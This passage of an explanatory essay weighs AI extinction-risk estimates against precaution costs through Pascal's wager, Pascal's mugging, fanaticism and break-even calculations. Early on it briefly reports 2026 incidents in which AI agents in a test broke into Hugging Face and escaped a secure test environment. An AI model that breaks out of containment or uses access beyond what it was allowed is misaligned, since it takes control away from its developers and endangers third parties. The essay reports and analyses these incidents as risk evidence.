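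Price answers that people who manage risks rarely have better evidence. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and their warning was right. When doing nothing is also an option, somebody has to choose using imprecise and disputed judgements. Irving likewise says that people will have to act despite the uncertainty. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely, as they claim.

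Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, much like Doctorow's side-bet. In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour making society more resilient over restricting who may develop AI. They still disagree with Price about who has to prove their case. Price puts the burden on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. More data about AI would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly political.

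Another reply is that evidence can change these estimates, while it can hardly change a credence in Pascal's God. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a Fortune headline that ran alongside Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026).

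Some people became more worried in 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he threw away a draft on the subject, begun before he knew about the "more disturbing aspects" of the Hugging Face incident. He now takes the danger more seriously but is too uncertain to defend a particular figure. Concern also extends beyond safety specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop the development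 of the most advanced systems.

Sceptics can answer that changing one's mind is not the same as getting closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that few participants changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that forecasters do revise their views on how fast AI will progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that people can make and check such forecasts.

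The incidents of 2026 support part of the argument, because they show that AI agents can do things their developers did not intend and can get past the barriers meant to contain them. They do not show how often such a failure would lead to extinction. They could even lower the risk, since some of the institute's panel expect warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe reaches that scale. The evidence makes a probability near zero hard to defend, but it is not enough to decide between 2 percent and 20 percent.

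### A break-even example

Whether that gap matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose that governments could agree to delay advanced AI for some years, and that this would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth of whatever it is now. Suppose also that the delay would hold back new medicines, and that 20 million people would die as a result. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the expected number of lives saved is:

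probability of extinction × 0.1 × 8 billion

| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Lives lost through delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 20 million | Delay |
| 1% | 8 million | 20 million | Do not delay |
| 1 in a sextillion | 0.0000000000008 | 20 million | Do not delay |

The break-even point is 2.5 percent, because 2.5 percent of 800 million is 20 million. A person who accepts Irving's estimate should support the delay, and a person who accepts Brennan's should oppose it, even though both take the danger seriously. In Pascal's calculation, the answer is the same at every probability above zero. Gowers writes that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million expected lives and would surely be worth doing. That is the same reduction as in the 1 percent row, and it is worth making only if it saves more lives than it loses.

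Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism matters in this example because the medians in the earlier table lie on both sides of the break-even point of 2.5 percent, so the available estimates can't settle whether the delay is justified. The estimates are more useful for judging less harmful precautions. If the precaution led to 2 million deaths instead of 20 million, the break-even point would fall to 0.25 percent, and even the superforecasters' median would be high enough. The calculation also assumes that the delay reduces the risk. If the delay were just as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, which could happen if development moved to less careful companies, the expected benefit would be zero at any probability of extinction.

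If the probability is one in a sextillion, the expected benefit is about two thousandths of a second of one person's life. The delay could then be justified only by counting people who might live in the future, and it would take about 200 octillion of them (a 2 followed by 29 zeros).

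## Pascal's mugging and the small difference one person can make

Critics of multiplying a one-in-a-sextillion chance by octillions of future people often call the calculation "Pascal's mugging", after a puzzle that Yudkowsky published in 2007. Unlike Pascal's wager, with which people often confuse it, the mugging involves only finite stakes, and Yudkowsky did not want anyone to accept it.

### The puzzle

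In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. That number is too large to write out. Even the much smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nearly everyone would keep the five dollars, but it is hard to say why, because paying seems to have the higher expected value.

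The obvious answer is that the stranger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky quantifies this with a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. He treats a hypothesis as a computer program and measures its length in bits, the ones and zeros needed to write it. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's probability before any evidence is considered, so 20 extra bits divide it by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

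A stake can grow much faster than its description, so halving a claim's probability for each bit in the description doesn't always offset the stake. Yudkowsky's 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, changes the threat into an offer. Suppose the stranger promises to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of his powers and motives would plausibly take more than 332 bits, and 2³³² is about a googol, so the expected number of lives saved is less than one. If he changes one word and promises a googolplex, a 1 followed by a googol zeros, the description would need more than a googol bits to have the same effect. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

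The problem arises even without a mugger, because expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, including ones that nobody has mentioned. There is always a slightly more complicated hypothesis with a vastly larger stake, so the terms keep growing and the sum never converges. Yudkowsky was also thinking about how to design an AI, since a machine programmed to maximise expected value might hand over the money even though a person can dismiss the mugger.

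Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. When the mugger offers money, Pascal becomes more doubtful as the sum goes up. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected return is 100 days, so he hands over the wallet. He might have kept it if he had heard the promise before settling on a probability. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to raise the real problem, because he would happily assign the mugger's promise a probability low enough to make the deal a bad one.

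| | Pascal's wager | Pascal's mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Infinite | Finite, but as large as the mugger likes |
| Probability needed | Anything above zero | Depends on the stake, which the mugger can raise |
| Author's purpose | Pascal wanted readers to accept the argument | Yudkowsky wanted to know what is wrong with it |
| Opposite possibilities | Infinite rewards and punishments leave no clear answer | Finite ones almost never cancel exactly |

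The many-gods objection is less useful against the mugger than against Pascal's original wager. One commenter under the 2007 post argued that paying could as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, just as typing "QWERTYUIOP" might anger whoever runs the simulation. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a slight tendency to do so favors paying, because the stake is so large that a difference in the hundredth decimal place of the probabilities would outweigh everything else a person cares about.

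### Possible repairs and their costs

One repair is to set an upper limit on value, so that each additional life adds less than the one before and the mugger can never promise enough. This has strange results even without a mugger. Suppose the value of n people living good lives is 1 − 1/n². Ten people are then worth 0.99, and no population is worth more than 1. Someone using this formula would choose ten good lives for certain over a 90 percent chance of a trillion, which is worth about 0.9. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that a limit makes the value of helping people here depend on what has happened far away. If enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would be worth almost nothing.

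Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested another repair in 1714: treat very small probabilities as zero. The result then depends on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years is worth having, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each so improbable that the rule would ignore it. A pedestrian who never looks before crossing the road also takes a tiny risk each time, but a much larger one over a lifetime. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that ignores only the most extreme outcomes, which avoids the problem with the ten happy years, but they find other faults in it.

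Yudkowsky prefers an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people out of N can ever be in a position to decide what happens to all N, so before considering any evidence, a person should put the probability of being in that position at roughly 1 in N. This "leverage penalty" grows as fast as the number of people in the mugger's promise, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

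The penalty can also make a person unable to learn. Yudkowsky calls such a person a "Pascal's Muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. The mugger promises this person a googolplex lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers, but the Muggle still refuses, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more evidence than a human brain can receive. Then a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. The Muggle has to reject these too, because if they are true, humanity could one day have a googolplex descendants, and people alive now could prevent them from ever existing.

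Yudkowsky sees a partial solution. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1 in N to a billion in N. With N lives at stake, paying five dollars would then save an expected billion lives. The Muggle should now pay, while still believing that the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "overly clever". He says that if he saw the sky open, he would decide that his original probability had been wrong. He considers the problem far from solved.

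Beckstead and Thomas show that any solution will have some unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. He then offers 100 years with a probability about 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in a sextillion of working.

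A person who thinks the final ticket is better than the original accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. On this view, a large enough prize makes a gamble better than a modest but guaranteed good, however small the chance of winning. A person who stops trading along the way is timid, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means rejecting transitivity, and few philosophers want to do that.

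Fanaticism also makes Pascal's original argument hard to escape, since Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. It can even affect people who only suspect that fanaticism is true. If they handle their uncertainty about ethics by calculating expected value, the fanatical theory will dominate the result.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that decision theory fails when the values are huge, and that people can sometimes do without it. Anyone who accepts this still has to decide how large a value must be before decision theory fails. The lives of the eight billion people alive today are probably not a large enough value, because governments routinely plan for wars and pandemics that could kill millions.

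Yudkowsky likewise says that stakes no larger than the known universe do not cause the problem he had in mind. He complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for feeling mugged by a high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not the probability involved is low. This made him regret inventing the term.

### The case against small contributions

The accusation is more plausible when it concerns one person's decision. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10 percent and still doubt that another researcher, or another $1,000, would change it noticeably. Almost everyone's effect on the risk is tiny, and some people make up for that by multiplying it by the number of people who might ever live.

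*Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a criticism of this argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews. Suppose the future could contain 10⁵² lives. A donation that reduces the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ then saves an expected 10³⁵ lives, while one that reduces it by 10⁻⁶⁵ saves an expected ten-trillionth of a life. The argument depends on knowing which of these a donation would do, and Matthews does not think anyone understands the risk well enough to tell. In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo similarly says that a very low probability estimate usually reflects poor information, unlike the known odds of a lottery.

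The same multiplication can also justify almost anything. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger sits in a pub and asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. He does not need magic powers, because any everyday action has some infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. If vast future populations justify a donation to AI safety however small its chance of helping, they may also justify buying the pint.

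Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this kind of reasoning in 2011. In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, he reports meeting many people who thought that charities working against extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would justify supporting them. He asks readers to imagine that they can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. If they guess wildly that the same money would save two lives through medical research, then by a simple calculation, letting the child drown has the higher expected value.

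Karnofsky's solution is to combine each estimate with what experience suggests about how much good actions usually do. Suppose that, in some unit, actions have an average value of 0 and typically differ from it by about 1. Somebody then claims that an action is worth X, but the evidence is so poor that the typical error is also X. If both follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is:

X ÷ (X² + 1)

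A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a badly supported promise counts for less as it gets bigger. If the evidence is good, the estimate hardly changes. Karnofsky admitted that he trusted his intuitions more than the formula, which depends on the bell curves and on choosing the right experience for comparison.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky applied the criticism to Yudkowsky's own research institute. Supporters had told him that even if the institute's arguments were weak and its staff not very capable, its goal was important enough to justify donations at "a tiny probability of success". Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected the argument. He considered work on existential risk a fairly promising area for donors, but he thought the institute needed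 to show that it was likely to succeed.

### Why a small share is not necessarily a mugging

Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should appeal to tiny probabilities, but he distinguished a whole effort's chance of success from each dollar's share of that chance. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each dollar's share must be very small. He thought the comparison with Pascal would be fair only if the whole effort had a tiny chance. His warning against planning a life around a 1-in-10,000 chance is consistent with this, since it concerned the plan as a whole. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes the same reply, and remarks that people tend to call an argument a wager only when it would require them to change their lives.

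Asteroid defence is a helpful comparison. The chance that a civilisation-ending asteroid will hit the Earth in any given century is roughly between one in ten million and one in a million, and any single astronomer lowers it by much less than that. Yet most people are glad that astronomers look for asteroids and that engineers have tested ways to deflect them.

Voting also offers a small chance of a large benefit. In an election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is about one in ten million, or perhaps one in a million in a close race. If the better party would make each of 10 million people $1,000 better off, the total benefit is $10 billion, and one vote has an expected value of at least $1,000 to the public. People who reject every one-in-a-million chance as a mugging would have to reject this reason for voting too.

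These comparisons show that a small chance of making a difference can be worth taking, but not that AI safety workers have even a small chance. Astronomers know roughly how often asteroids hit the Earth, and anyone can count voters, but AI safety workers have no such solid basis for estimating their chances. In a talk supporting Yudkowsky's institute, the speaker supposed that if people did learn to make AI safe, there was a 30 percent chance that the institute's current work would be the reason. Yudkowsky thought this was arguably too low. A critic replied that donors would need to be 30 percent confident that humanity would survive with the institute's work and die without it, and that no donor could be that sure.

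### An example with 10,000 workers

Gowers makes the argument easier to check by supposing that mathematicians could together reduce AI risk by 0.1 percentage points, worth about 8.2 million expected lives. His October 2026 post was partly about Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty would probably do far more than mathematicians can, but he wants everyone to help.

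If 10,000 people do the work and share the credit equally, each reduces the probability of extinction by one in ten million, which saves about 820 lives in expectation. The table compares this with a less effective project and with a one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving a septillion people (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

| Case | One person's chance of preventing extinction | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
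|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's figure, 10,000 workers | 1 in 10 million | 8.2 billion | 820 |
| An effect 1,000 times smaller | 1 in 10 billion | 8.2 billion | 0.82 |
| Astronomical future population | 1 in a sextillion | 1 septillion | 1,000 |

The septillion case has a slightly higher expected value than Gowers's, but there are good reasons to trust it less. Gowers's case counts only people who are already alive. A sceptic can also argue that 0.1 percentage points is too optimistic. If the effect were a thousand times smaller, a whole career would save less than one expected life, and the worker could probably do more good in another job. In the septillion case, no evidence could show whether the chance is one in a sextillion or a thousand times lower, and anyone who conceded the lower figure could restore the result by adding three zeros to the future population. If the calculation counted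 only people alive today, the expected benefit would be less than a hundred-billionth of a life.

Society as a whole can also justify spending on AI risk without counting future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Removing only a hundredth of that risk would still be worth $1,000 per person. A donor can therefore have a reason to give without considering future generations, though many advocates do care about them, and Yudkowsky thinks they are the main reason to put existential risk ahead of other causes.

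The more serious doubt is whether the work reduces the risk at all. Gowers only assumes that it does, and dividing his figure by 10,000 does not make it more reliable. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect would be harmful. He believed the work encouraged people to build powerful AI systems that act on their own goals, when software that only gives advice would be safer.

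Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the 10,000 workers reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance that they increase it by the same amount. Each worker then saves an expected 164 lives instead of 820. If the chances are reversed, each worker causes an expected 164 deaths. Karnofsky complained that the institute had set few clear goals for measuring its progress, which left donors with little way to tell which case was closer to the truth.
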